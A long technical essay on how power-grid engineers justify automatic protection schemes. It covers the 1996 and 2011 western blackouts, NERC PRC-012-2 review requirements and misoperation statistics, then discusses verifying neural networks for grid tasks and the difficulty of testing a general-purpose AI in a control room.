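A 50 percent change at individual substations is severe, and a utility would normally design for more than one operating point. Even so, the experiment shows that a label such as "peak demand" is a poor guide to whether a setting will work. The simulations also used the DC approximation, which cannot detect voltage problems or generators falling out of step, so the real failure rate could be higher. Rangarajan and Roald suggest designing for several operating points or updating the settings as conditions change.

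### The western outage of August 1996

These results depend on the model behaving like the real grid, which engineers test mainly by comparing it with recordings of past disturbances. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes the usual steps. Engineers pick a disturbance that instruments recorded well, reconstruct the operating point just before it, and simulate the same event. If the simulated and recorded curves differ, they look for the component whose model is wrong.

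The best-known failure of this test followed the blackout of 10 August 1996, when the western grid of North America split into four parts and about 7.5 million customers lost power. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) reconstructed the blackout at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest.

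At 15:42 a line carrying 1,300 megawatts sagged close to a tree and tripped, and its power moved to other lines. About five minutes later, two smaller parallel lines failed. Thirteen generators at the McNary dam then began to trip, one after another, because the equipment protecting their voltage controls malfunctioned. Power started to swing back and forth across the grid about once every four seconds. The swings grew, and 75 seconds after the first McNary trip the lines between Oregon and California opened.

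The engineers entered this sequence into the standard model that western utilities used for planning. In the simulation the swings died away. The voltage did not decline, the frequency fell only 60 percent as far as it had in reality, and the grid survived.

The engineers had given the model every important event, and it still predicted the wrong outcome, so an incomplete list of contingencies could not explain this result. Anyone who had studied that exact sequence in advance would have concluded that it was safe.

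Kosterev and colleagues made five changes:

1. They replaced a simple model of the direct-current line to southern California, which had two terminals, with a detailed one that had four, like the real line.
2. They added the automatic controls that raised output at three large hydroelectric plants after the McNary trips. In reality this extra power put more stress on lines that were already heavily loaded.
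3. They removed the governor response of large steam generators, many of which take minutes to increase their output.
4. They added the slower voltage controls at plants on the lower Columbia River.
5. They changed the model of demand to include more motors, because it was a hot Saturday with heavy use of air conditioning and irrigation pumps.

With these changes, the simulated swings grew, as the real ones had. Just before the grid split, the recorded swings had a frequency of 0.217 hertz and a damping of −7.6 percent (negative damping means the swings grow). The simulation gave 0.208 hertz and −6.4 percent.

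This is a good match, but the engineers had the recordings as they made the changes. They adjusted the demand model last, because the simulated swings were still dying away too fast. The first four changes are more convincing, since they describe how particular equipment worked. Matching one past event is still weaker evidence than predicting a new one. Kosterev (2013) accepted this limit for demand models in a later talk, *System Model Validation*, saying that engineers can tune them to reproduce past events, but that they can predict future events in principle and not in detail.

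*Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015) reports that Western utilities responded by requiring tests of power plants, with updates every five years, and used the results to correct the model. The updates matter because new generators and appliances behave differently from old ones, so a model that was once accurate can become wrong. Allen and Kosterev warn that small errors that seem insignificant individually add up over time.

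### Solar farms, batteries and data centres

The newest problems involve equipment that connects to the grid through power electronics and whose behaviour depends heavily on software settings. Since 2016, ten large disturbances in North America have caused solar farms and similar plants to cut their output unexpectedly, by nearly 15,000 megawatts in total. Planning studies had not predicted the major events, and NERC could not reproduce them in simulations afterwards, according to its *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025).

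To find out why, NERC (2025) asked owners for their plants' settings and compared those from 150 plants with the models. One setting is the voltage at which a plant switches into a special mode for riding through a disturbance. The low-voltage value that owners reported from the field matched the grid-wide model in only 27 percent of comparisons, and the high-voltage value matched in 37 percent.

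Two versions of the same owner's model data agreed far more often, in 93 percent of comparisons for the low-voltage setting, so checking one file against another would have missed most of the errors. Some mismatches may come from the survey, because owners typed in the values by hand and many needed help from manufacturers or consultants to find them. But planners can't rely on models submitted by owners who don't know their own settings.

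Settings can also change after a study. A plant can pass every test when it connects and then behave differently after a software update, even with the same equipment. NERC asked owners to make sure that updates do not reset controls to their factory values. ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026), a summary from the Texas grid operator, lists such resets among the causes of four disturbances in the western grid in 2024.

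Wrong models of this kind weaken the warrant for automation elsewhere on the grid. If a simulated solar farm keeps running at a voltage that would make the real one cut its output, the study will underestimate the shortfall that load shedding has to cover.

When large data centres disconnect, they create the opposite imbalance by leaving too much generation. In July 2024, several disconnected after a disturbance, removing 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to MRO's *Inadequate Inverter Performance and Modeling*. Most planners were not ready to study such events. In May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* reported that grid companies generally lacked adequate processes for handling these loads.

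NERC urged planners to collect the settings of each data centre's protection and backup power supplies, and to add the sudden loss of several data centres to their contingency lists. It also recommended testing each site with its computers running, if possible at voltages 10 percent above and below normal, and installing recorders so engineers can compare the model with real disturbances. A significant change of use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, should trigger a new study even if the building and its grid connection stay the same.

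None of these measures is mandatory. On 16 July 2026, US regulators ordered NERC to write binding standards for computing loads (Troutman Energy Report, *NERC News*). FERC (2026) expects proposed rules by 31 December for registering the companies responsible for these loads, and a plan for further standards is due by 1 March 2027.

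## Checking what happens when the action fails or fires by mistake

The simulations so far assume that the scheme detects the event, trips the right amount of generation, and otherwise does nothing. Real equipment is less dependable, so before a RAS enters service in North America, its owner also has to show what the grid would do if the scheme failed or acted when nothing was wrong, and another organisation has to agree.

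The rules are in NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes*, which engineers call PRC-012-2. They took effect in January 2021 and are still current. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), an August briefing from the Texas reliability organisation, lists no successor among the standards due to take effect in the next few years. Shortly before the rules were approved, Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, counted 552 schemes that the rules would cover, just over half of them in the western grid.

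### What the reviewer receives

The owner of a proposed scheme sends a file to the reliability coordinator, which oversees a wide area of the grid and can give orders to the companies in it. The file lists the contingencies the scheme must handle and the action it will take. It summarises the simulations, including their dates and the operating points and contingencies they covered. It also contains drawings, logic, settings, details of the communications equipment, any plans for the grid that will affect the scheme, and a procedure for testing it.

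NERC has reliability coordinators review remedial action schemes because they can see neighbouring systems and are less likely to have a stake in the result. A scheme's owner often profits from the extra power transfers it allows, and may overlook risks to someone else's customers.

The reviewer has four months, unless the reviewer and the owner agree on another schedule. Working from a checklist, the reviewer checks whether the action will solve the problem it is meant to solve, whether it is fast enough, whether the arming conditions make sense, and whether the scheme could interfere with another scheme or with ordinary relays. The reviewer can also ask for anything else that bears on reliability. NERC recommends a panel that includes experts in planning, operations, protection and telecommunications. If the reviewer finds a problem, the owner must resolve it before the scheme can enter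 service.

The reviewer can block the scheme, but the checklist does not require the reviewer to repeat the simulations. If the owner's model is wrong in the way the western planning model was in 1996, a careful reviewer could still approve the scheme.

### One faulty component

The owner has to show that if any single component of the scheme malfunctions and triggers it by mistake, the grid will remain stable without cascading, equipment will stay within its ratings, and voltages will stay within limits during and after the disturbance. For the hydroelectric plant in the earlier example, engineers would simulate a false trip of two units under the conditions where it would do the most harm, such as late at night.

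To check what happens when the scheme fails to act, the owner assumes that the contingency happens and one component of the scheme doesn't work. The grid must still meet the requirements for that contingency. With a single controller, the hydroelectric plant would fail this check, because it would fall out of step if a line opened at full output and the controller didn't act.

The obvious remedy is a second controller with its own sensors and communications. Henneberg and Erwin mention several alternatives, including "overarming", which means preparing to trip more than necessary. The plant could send trip signals to three units, so that two would still trip if one breaker stuck. But if all three breakers worked, the city would lose 750 megawatts instead of 500, whether the trip was needed or a false operation. Overarming also doesn't protect against a fault in a controller that all three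 units share.

Some schemes guard against extreme events, for which the planning standard sets no performance requirements. Such a scheme may fail to act without breaking any rule, but it must still pass the test for inadvertent operation. Henneberg and Erwin say this encourages designs in which two of three devices must agree before anything trips. If each device independently fails on one in 1,000 of the occasions when it should act, at least two fail together on about three in a million. A false operation also happens only if two devices are wrong at once. Voting therefore reduces both kinds of error, but it requires a third device.

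This arithmetic assumes that the devices fail independently. If an engineer enters the same wrong setting in all three devices, they will all produce the same wrong output. The tests cover one faulty component at a time, so they can also miss failures that occur when every component works correctly but in a situation the scheme's designers never considered.

### Schemes with limited impact

A scheme is exempt from both tests if the reviewer accepts that it has "limited impact", meaning that neither operating by mistake nor failing to act could cause or contribute to a cascade, an uncontrolled separation of the grid, instability, voltage collapse or poorly damped oscillations. NERC gives the example of a scheme that disconnects load or generation to relieve an overloaded line. Its owner would have to show that the grid can withstand losing that load or generation unnecessarily, and that the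 overload would harm only a small area if the scheme didn't act.

To get the exemption, the owner still has to study what happens when the action fails and when it fires by mistake. The label relaxes the standard the results must meet, since damage inside the small area is acceptable. The same idea might suit an AI system whose permitted actions could do little harm.

PRC-012-2 gave older schemes in the West an easier route by accepting those that western reviewers had already classed as local. That classification depended on what would happen if the scheme failed to operate. Among other conditions, the resulting loss had to be below 300 megawatts of load and below 1,000 megawatts of generation. The definition did not cover what would happen if the scheme operated by mistake. Planners have to check these earlier classifications in their first evaluation under the new rules, which was due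 by 1 January 2026 for existing schemes.

### What reopens the review

Approval applies to a particular design. If the owner makes what NERC calls a functional modification, the scheme goes back to the reviewer before the new version enters service. Examples, most of them NERC's own, show most clearly which changes count.

| Change to the scheme | New review? |
|---|---|
| Monitor an additional line | Yes |
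| Trip a different set of generators | Yes |
| Replace a relay and use the new one to add logic | Yes |
| Add or remove a backup controller | Yes |
| Replace a relay with one that does the same job | No |
| Correct an error in the existing logic | No |
| Lower the arming level from 500 to 450 megawatts | No |
| Raise a load-shedding trigger from 1,000 to 1,100 amps | No |

Retiring a scheme also requires a review, because the grid may have come to depend on it.

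The last two rows of the table are surprising because a trigger level decides whether the scheme acts at all, so a small change to it can matter as much as new logic. NERC presumably wanted to let owners adjust settings without waiting months for permission. Making a scheme arm earlier is often prudent, but the exemption also covers changes that make it arm later.

A scheme can also become unsuitable because the grid around it changes. A new line or power station nearby may make its action too small, too large or unnecessary. The planning coordinator, which is responsible for longer-term studies of an area, must therefore evaluate every scheme at least once every five years. It checks that the scheme still solves the original problem, that it doesn't interfere with other automation, and that the grid can still tolerate the scheme failing or firing by mistake. After the evaluation, the scheme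 may be kept, modified or retired.

Owners must also test the equipment itself, every six years for most schemes and every twelve for those with limited impact. They can test it in overlapping segments, and a correct operation in service counts as a test of the parts that took part. The interval matters because a broken component may go unnoticed in a scheme that rarely has to do anything. Suppose that hidden faults disable a scheme once in 100 years on average. A fault that appears at a random moment between tests remains for half the interval on average, so the chance of failure on a demand on the system is roughly

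interval between tests / (2 × 100 years).

A single copy of a scheme would be out of action 3 percent of the time if tested every six years, and 6 percent if tested every twelve. Two independent copies, tested together every six years, would both be out of action about 0.12 percent of the time. For schemes already in service when the rules took effect, the first six-year tests are due by 1 January 2027, according to Coyne.

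After a scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should, the owner has 120 days to analyse what happened. The owner must establish whether the conditions called for action, whether the scheme did what its designers intended, whether it solved the problem, and whether it had harmful side effects, which can occur even when a scheme works as intended. If the owner finds a deficiency, it has six months from reporting the deficiency to submit a plan for correcting it. The standard sets no deadline for completing the correction, which follows the timetable in the plan.

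### The Southwest blackout of September 2011

Many of these requirements are easier to understand after looking at a blackout in which two automatic schemes worked as designed.

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, San Diego was drawing power from Arizona over a 500-kilovolt line and from the north over five 230-kilovolt lines that passed through the San Onofre nuclear power station. The smaller network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in the desert east of the city, ran parallel to these routes. At San Onofre, Southern California Edison had installed a scheme that would open all five northern lines if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps.

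A technician in Arizona skipped a step while isolating equipment, and a 500-kilovolt line tripped. This was a single contingency, which the grid should have withstood. The same line had tripped in July without serious consequences, but this time the current on the northern lines climbed for almost eleven minutes. Most of the figures below come from FERC's *Sequence of Events* (2012).

| Time | Event | Combined current before the next event |
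|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The line from Arizona trips | 5,900 amps |
| 15:28:16 | Two overloaded Imperial transformers begin to trip | 6,700 amps |
| 15:32:10 | A third Imperial transformer trips | 7,200 amps |
| 15:35:40 | Transformers and a power plant near Yuma, Arizona, begin to trip | 7,800 amps |
| 15:37:55 | Another Imperial line trips | 8,400 amps |
| 15:37:58 | A scheme on the "S Line" trips generators in Mexico | 9,500 amps |
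| 15:38:02 | The same scheme opens the S Line | 8,700 amps |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme opens all five northern lines | None |

The first two transformers tripped so quickly because their relays allowed only 127 percent of the normal rating, and the loss of the Arizona line pushed the load to 130 percent. Forty-four minutes earlier, Imperial's monitoring software had shown that losing one of these transformers would overload the other beyond its trip point, but the utility did not act. The third transformer lasted about four minutes longer because someone had mistakenly set its relay to trip at 207 percent instead of the 120 percent Imperial intended.

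Operators had time to act on the northern lines, but less than they thought. California ISO staff believed they had 30 minutes to bring the flow back below its official limit of 2,500 megawatts, and they called on small power plants that needed 10 to 20 minutes to start. None of their alarms showed how close the current was to the San Onofre trigger, which corresponded to about 3,100 megawatts. San Diego's utility estimated afterwards that it could have disconnected about 240 megawatts of demand in two and a half minutes, but nobody asked it to.

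When the five lines opened, San Diego, Yuma and northern Baja California were cut off together, with far too little generation. Load shedding went through all its steps but, as in Spain and Portugal in 2025, could not save the area. In Baja California it disconnected 512 megawatts of demand, but generators producing about 590 megawatts tripped at almost the same time, so the shortage there got worse. The whole area was blacked out within 17 seconds. Counting the Imperial district, about 2.7 million customers lost power, some for 12 hours.

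The two reactors at San Onofre also shut down, even though the scheme had left them connected to the healthy grid to the north. Their turbines sped up briefly after the separation and tripped. Edison had not checked how the scheme would interact with the turbine controls at its own power station.

### Two schemes that escaped review

The San Onofre scheme had never operated before, and nobody had studied what it would do to neighbouring systems. Edison had classed it as a "safety net". WECC's definition of a remedial action scheme excluded safety nets at the time, although NERC's definition covered the San Onofre scheme. Edison therefore believed it had no duty to study the scheme's effect on the grid, and didn't submit the scheme to WECC's reviewers.

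Federal and industry investigators later simulated the afternoon without it. In the simulation, San Diego and Baja California kept their power, with only minor overloads near San Onofre, but the Imperial district still collapsed. The investigators' findings conflict on whether Yuma would have collapsed too.

The investigators also simulated a false operation, in which all five lines opened with nothing else wrong. If San Diego's demand was above about 3,500 megawatts, the voltage could collapse and black out both the city and Baja California. In 2010, demand exceeded that level for 851 hours, almost a tenth of the year. The investigators urged the owner and the grid operator to check this risk promptly and to consider switching the scheme off in the meantime, which they did not think would endanger the grid.

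The S Line scheme escaped review because WECC had classed it as local, and local schemes received no periodic assessment. The S Line connects San Diego's network to the Imperial district. Engineers installed the scheme to protect Imperial's only transformer of a certain type from overload, and to protect Imperial's network if two circuits failed at a substation near San Diego. By 2011 Imperial had installed another transformer, and changes at the substation had dealt with the other problem, so the scheme was arguably obsolete, but it was still switched on.

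The scheme tripped generators in Mexico when power flowing towards Imperial exceeded 269 megawatts, and opened the line above 289 megawatts. By then, Imperial was using it to prevent an overload on a transformer at its El Centro substation. The scheme removed 432 megawatts of generation that San Diego needed, although the transformer was in no danger. The transformer was carrying 38 percent of its normal rating when the scheme acted, and its own relay would not have tripped it below 178 percent.

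Investigators then simulated alternatives to this action. If the scheme had opened the S Line without tripping the generators, the current on the northern lines would have settled at about 7,730 amps, and only the Imperial district would have lost power. But if the scheme had not acted at all, the current would have stayed above 8,000 amps, and the San Onofre scheme would still have blacked out San Diego. So retiring the obsolete scheme would not have been enough to prevent the city's blackout that afternoon. San Diego would have needed a scheme that opened the S Line but left the generators connected.

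### How often protection goes wrong

Blackouts on this scale are too rare to give a failure rate, but utilities report every misoperation of their protection systems. A misoperation can be a failure to trip, a slow trip or an unnecessary trip. NERC calculates the misoperation rate by dividing the number of misoperations by the total number of operations, as ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes.

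NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) gives 1,085 misoperations among 19,370 operations in 2024, or 5.6 percent. The rate in 2020 was 6.4 percent. More recent regional figures are mixed. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) shows the rate in Texas rising from 4.6 percent in 2024 to 6.0 percent in 2025. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, expected the Midwest to stay near 6 percent. In the western grid, WECC reported 4.55 percent for 2024, the lowest in five years, and its *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 4.3 percent for the last quarter of 2025.

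These figures are mostly about ordinary relays, so they are only a rough guide to remedial action schemes. The 5.6 percent rate also includes relays that tripped when they should have done nothing, so it does not mean that relays fail one time in 18 when they should act. The rate also depends on how often relays have something to respond to. In the Northeast, it rose from 8.3 percent in 2023 to 12.3 percent in 2024. Misoperations rose from 145 to 191, partly because of flooding, but total operations also fell. If total operations had stayed at the 2023 level, the 2024 rate would have been 10.9 percent.

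People's mistakes caused 43 percent of the 2024 misoperations in NERC's count. Incorrect settings accounted for 26 percent, equipment left in the wrong condition after work for 9 percent, and design errors and logic errors for 4 percent each. In the western grid, incorrect settings alone caused 41 percent, according to WECC. Settings are the numbers entered into a device to apply the results of a study, so even a perfect simulation offers no protection if somebody enters the wrong number.

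Failures to trip are less common than unnecessary trips but usually worse, because a short circuit stays on the grid until breakers further away respond. The western grid had six failures or slow trips during short circuits in the last quarter of 2025, which WECC considered more than usual. Misoperations of all kinds also occur in many larger disturbances, including 34 of the 60 transmission events that NERC analysed for 2024, although that count doesn't show how many of those events they caused.

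### Weak studies or missing ones

The 2011 blackout gives some reason to doubt offline studies as a warrant for automatic action. The companies involved had done many studies, which supported limits of 2,200 megawatts on the northern lines and 1,800 on the line from Arizona. The cascade began when flows were at only 59 and 78 percent of those limits. Most of the day-ahead studies left out Imperial's lower-voltage network, which turned out to carry about 12 percent of the power that the Arizona line had been carrying. The models also had errors. The impedance (opposition to current) of the first transformers to trip differed by a factor of two between two WECC models, enough to change the transformers' estimated loading by about 16 percent.

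The San Onofre scheme supports a different conclusion because no study had been done that could have been wrong. A simple test would have exposed the danger: simulating the opening of the five lines on a busy day to see whether the voltage held. An engineer could have run it years earlier without predicting anything about a technician in Arizona or a transformer in the desert. PRC-012-2 now requires a test for false operation, and a scheme that could black out San Diego by mistake could not properly be classified as having limited impact.

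The S Line scheme is a harder case. Engineers doing a five-year evaluation would probably have questioned its purpose, and comparing its settings with the transformer's would have shown that it acted far too early. But predicting that it would help set off the San Onofre scheme would have required simulating both schemes on a grid that had already lost the Arizona line, several transformers and a power plant. Henneberg and Erwin counted 282 schemes in the western grid, which makes about 40,000 possible pairs, even without considering which other equipment might be out of service. Most pairs are too far apart to matter, but engineers who are required to avoid harmful interactions must still decide which ones to look for.

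On balance, the blackout is stronger evidence against acting without a study than against studies. It also shows how important the rules on what must be studied are. An earlier version of the standard would have required an assessment of these schemes at least every five years, but it relied on regional procedures that NERC had not supplied, and FERC would neither approve nor reject it without them. The replacement took effect more than nine years after the blackout.

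The replacement, PRC-012-2, would still let an owner lower the trigger of a scheme like San Onofre's from 10,000 amps to 8,000 without asking the reviewer first. That change could have decided the outcome in 2011. The current on the northern lines peaked at about 9,500 amps, so with a trigger of 10,000 the San Onofre scheme would probably not have acted and San Diego would have kept its power.

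## Trying to list or prove what an AI system will do

To justify an AI system's grid actions with offline studies, engineers would have to predict those actions as well as the grid's response. The easiest case is a small neural network that does one grid task, with a fixed set of numbers as input and another as output.

### Bounding a small network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. In the most common design, it outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, and once it stops, the same inputs always give the same output.

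Suppose a network reads the demand in two towns, a and b, each between 0 and 100 megawatts, and sets a generator that can produce at most 150. It has two neurons:

neuron 1 = max(0, a + b − 100)

neuron 2 = max(0, a − b)

generator setting = neuron 1 + neuron 2

An engineer wants to know whether the setting can ever exceed 150. Trying a million combinations of demand wouldn't settle it, since there are infinitely many. Bounding each neuron separately covers them all quickly. Neither neuron can exceed 100, so the setting can't exceed 200. This bound is correct, but it doesn't rule out a setting of 160. It is loose because neuron 1 reaches 100 only when b is 100 and neuron 2 only when b is 0, so they can't both reach 100 at once.

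The exact method checks each combination of active and inactive neurons separately. Within one combination, the network is a linear formula, so its largest value is easy to find.

| Active neurons | Generator setting | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 only | a + b − 100 | 100 |
| Neuron 2 only | a − b | 100 |
| Both | 2a − 100 | 100 |

The setting therefore never exceeds 100 megawatts, whatever the demand in the two towns. The proof is stronger than a contingency study in this respect, because a contingency study covers only the operating points that engineers simulate.

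The number of on/off combinations doubles with each neuron, reaching about 10⁴⁵ for 150 neurons. Verification programs avoid checking most of them individually by working with whole regions of inputs. They compute a quick bound on the network's output for the full range of inputs, split the range wherever the bound is too loose, and drop every piece that passes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to apply one such program to neural networks that control machines.

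### What researchers have proved about grid networks

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) applied these methods to power grids in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. They trained networks to classify operating points as safe or unsafe. A point was safe if the grid would stay within limits after the loss of any line on a list. They then turned each network into an optimisation problem with one on/off variable per neuron.

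Their smallest grid had nine buses (points where lines, generators or loads connect), and the neural network for it had four inputs and 150 neurons. They computed how far all four inputs could rise from their minimum before the network might stop classifying the grid as safe. With 80 percent of the network's weights set to zero, the answer was 32.7 percent of the range, and the computation took about two seconds. The full version took almost eight minutes. But the grid itself was safe only up to 31.7 percent, so although the proof about the network was correct, the network classified some unsafe conditions just above that limit as safe.

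For a network with 17 inputs and 400 neurons on a 162-bus grid, the solver had no answer after 50 minutes. It took 22 seconds on a thinned-out version of the network. In a harder test, also on a 162-bus grid but with 29 inputs and a more realistic grid model, the network classified 609 of 13,944 unsafe points as safe. Verification can help find such errors, but proving that a network is consistent cannot correct them. When Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 errors found through verification to the nine-bus training data, accuracy on new cases rose from 97.8 to 99.5 percent.

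Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, studied networks that choose how to run the grid, whereas a classifier only gives advice. Given the demand at every load, each network predicts the cheapest way to meet it. The grids had 57 to 793 buses, and the networks had three layers of 75 to 250 neurons. The researchers calculated how badly the predictions could break the grid's limits with each load anywhere between 60 and 100 percent of its normal maximum.

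The table gives their results for the 793-bus grid, with power converted at the usual 100 megawatts per unit. The network here predicts the voltage at every bus.

| Training method | Worst generator breach in 5,000 tests | Proven ceiling | Worst voltage breach in 5,000 tests | Proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75 MW | 382,000 MW | 1% | 5,300% |
| With a penalty for the worst case | 76 MW | 466 MW | 5% | 35% |

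The ceiling of 382,000 megawatts is 29 times the grid's total demand, so it mainly reflects how loose the bound is. Adding the penalty made the network much easier to bound but no better in tests. With the penalty, the network's true worst generator breach is between 76 and 466 megawatts. A possible voltage error of 35 percent beyond the limit is also far too large for a grid that operators keep within about five percent.

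The result for the 57-bus grid was much better. The researchers proved that the predicted voltages never imply an overloaded line, for any demand in the range. But those voltages match the real demand only approximately, with an average error at each load of 1.6 percent, compared with 15 percent on the 793-bus grid. The proofs also assume that every line is in service, so they don't cover even one contingency.

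Giraud and colleagues tried another design, in which the neural network sets only the generators and a conventional program calculates the rest of the grid. On the 118-bus grid, they proved that the neural network's voltage settings always stay within the generators' limits. They could not extend the proof to the line flows, because the conventional program calculates them, and in ordinary tests some lines exceeded their limits. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) had already noted that grid problems often require a verifier to include the grid's physical equations.

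Since then the methods have spread to larger and more varied neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of grid problems with up to 402 inputs and networks of 4,000 to 680,000 parameters (adjustable numbers). Each problem covers a small region around one pattern of demand. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) shows how to bound the outputs of networks that take the grid's layout as an input, including some that predict cascading failures. The demonstration uses a 24-bus grid.

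Verification programs can be wrong. Of the 13 in the 2026 competition, eight gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked the required evidence. The winner solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track and gave one such answer. The runner-up solved 3,108 and gave none. Its two developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. General-purpose AI may therefore speed up this kind of proof, even if nobody can yet prove in this way what such an AI system will do.

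### Learned load shedding

From about 2019, Qiuhua Huang, Renke Huang and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) trained neural networks to disconnect load in an emergency. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The emergency was low voltage that can persist after a short circuit, because stalled motors in air conditioners draw a heavy current. The researchers simulated short circuits of different durations at different places on a test grid. At each step the network could disconnect load, and it scored higher if the voltage recovered and fewer customers lost supply.

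In a contingency study, engineers use a list of events to test a scheme whose logic they wrote. In reinforcement learning, training on the listed scenarios also produces the logic, so good results on those scenarios are weak evidence that the network will handle others, and engineers need separate scenarios to test it. Because the weights no longer change after training, engineers can test the network in the usual way, by simulating every listed contingency with the network in control.

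With a learned scheme, engineers still can't reason about the cases between those they studied. If tripping two units at the hydroelectric plant keeps the grid stable at flows of 1,200 and 1,500 megawatts, it will probably do so at 1,350, because the action is the same. A learned scheme might disconnect 200 megawatts at one operating point, 210 at another, and nothing at a point between them. On a 14-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found a correctly classified operating point where changing the inputs by half a percent produced a wrong answer.

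A proof could fill the gaps, but it would have to account for feedback, because each action changes the grid and therefore the system's next input. A common approach is to find an energy-like quantity and prove that it falls at every step throughout a region of states. The control problems that Ladner and colleagues describe in detail have two to six variables, whereas a grid with 100 generators has at least 200, because each rotor has a speed and an angle.

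*Neural-Analytica Energy Functions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) addresses larger grids by training a network to supply the energy-like quantity. A program checks the network on a set of grid layouts, adds any counterexamples to the training data, and repeats until every layout passes. The method still depends on a list, now of grid layouts.

Mohamed, Kundur and Khalaf (2023) prefer to avoid neural networks for this kind of work. In *A Probabilistic Approach to Adaptive Protection in the Smart Grid*, they argue that such networks "cannot be easily verified or validated", and they set relays with a simpler statistical method that engineers can inspect. Their judgement is too strong for small classifiers, but it seems fair for a network that controls a large grid through a disturbance.

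### An afternoon in a control room

Suppose a utility lets a general-purpose AI switch lines and disconnect load. Three lines, A, B and C, supply a city, and B has been out for repairs since the morning. At 16:10 on a hot day, A trips. Line C now carries 560 megawatts. Its normal rating is 500 megawatts, but it can carry 600 for 15 minutes.

- According to the maintenance log, B is repaired and ready to return. Someone wrote that entry at noon. At 15:00 the crew found another fault and went back to work, and nobody updated the log.
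- A neighbouring operator sends a message offering to take about 80 megawatts off line C within ten minutes.
- The program that calculates the effects of the next contingency stopped at 15:50. Its screen still displays the last results, which were fine.

Closing line B would relieve C immediately, and it could kill someone on the crew.

*High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) reports that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or thousands of alarms, and that staff often depend on people at other companies. Staff also have to compare the outputs of separate tools themselves. Some important tasks are so rare that an operator may never perform them in a career.

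### What could go on the list

The electrical part, losing line A while line B is out, is a standard case that planners can study at different levels of demand.

Tool failures are manageable too. Cassiadoro and colleagues sort the systems operators rely on into 14 kinds. If each can be working, stopped, frozen or wrong, there are about 268 million combinations. But engineers could borrow the N-1 rule and study one failure at a time, leaving 42 cases.

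The neighbour's message is much harder, because people can word the same offer in endless ways. Most differences don't matter, but changing "can" to "can't" reverses the meaning. Engineers know that an electrical input of 561 megawatts will have nearly the same effect as one of 560. Text has no comparable measure of closeness, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) identifies this as a basic obstacle to proofs about language. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that nobody has an adequate mathematical model of changes in wording and meaning.

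Some relevant facts may not appear in any record. Donnot, Guyon and colleagues (2017) mention in *Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* that operators may know a particular breaker is in bad shape and rarely use it. A list drawn from the utility's databases could leave that out.

### The grid's list is incomplete too

Someone might object that this sets a higher standard for AI than for the grid, where planners accept an incomplete list as good enough for a relay scheme. They leave out nearly all combinations of failures, and the blackouts of 2011 and 2025 both involved sequences that nobody had studied.

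No list is complete, but planners usually have a reason for what they omit. They can estimate how rarely two unrelated lines fail together, and calculate that a line 1,000 kilometres away barely affects the flow on the line they are studying. A utility could count how often its maintenance log is out of date, but it could not calculate whether a log entry about line B will change how the AI interprets a message about line C.

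Omitting a case also leaves more unknown with an AI than with a fixed scheme. Engineers know what a fixed scheme will do even in a case they never studied, and are uncertain only about how the action will affect the grid. In an unlisted situation, they know neither what an AI will do nor what effect it will have.

This flexibility can be an advantage. An AI might telephone the crew, which no relay could do, and it might handle many unlisted situations better than a fixed scheme. That possibility is a reason to test the AI on many such situations, but it can't replace the test results.

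### A simulator with people in it

For the second part of the warrant, engineers would need a model of everything the AI responds to and affects. They already have a model of the grid, but the simulator would also have to produce alarms, log entries and tool outputs that fit the simulated grid, including realistic mistakes.

The AI is the easy part to simulate because engineers can run the actual system in the simulator, which is more faithful than any model of a generator. They would have to run each case several times if the AI's answers varied, and repeat the study if the supplier changed the AI model.

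The crew and the neighbouring operator are harder to simulate. Utilities train their staff in simulators where an instructor can play these roles, but at 20 scenarios a day this gives only about 5,000 in a working year. Another language model could play the roles thousands of times faster, but somebody would then have to show that the simulated neighbour behaves like a real one. After the 1996 blackout, engineers could compare their model with recorded swings in power. Recorded telephone calls would give some evidence of how people behave, but only when they are talking to human operators.

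### Writing down the right answer

The usual limits on flow, voltage and frequency would still apply to the AI. Engineers could also write some rules for its conduct, such as never energising a line under repair until the person in charge of the crew confirms that everyone is clear. Utilities already have such procedures. The rule works whatever errors the maintenance log contains, so nobody has to list them.

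Rules like this exclude bad actions but don't identify a good one. The AI could immediately disconnect 60 megawatts of demand, which would bring line C down to its normal rating but leave tens of thousands of homes without power in the heat. It could instead wait for the neighbour to remove 80 megawatts, which would bring the flow to 480 megawatts without disconnecting anyone. Waiting is better if the offer is reliable and nothing else trips in the next ten minutes, but the program that would show the consequences of another trip has failed. Experienced operators might well disagree about what to do.

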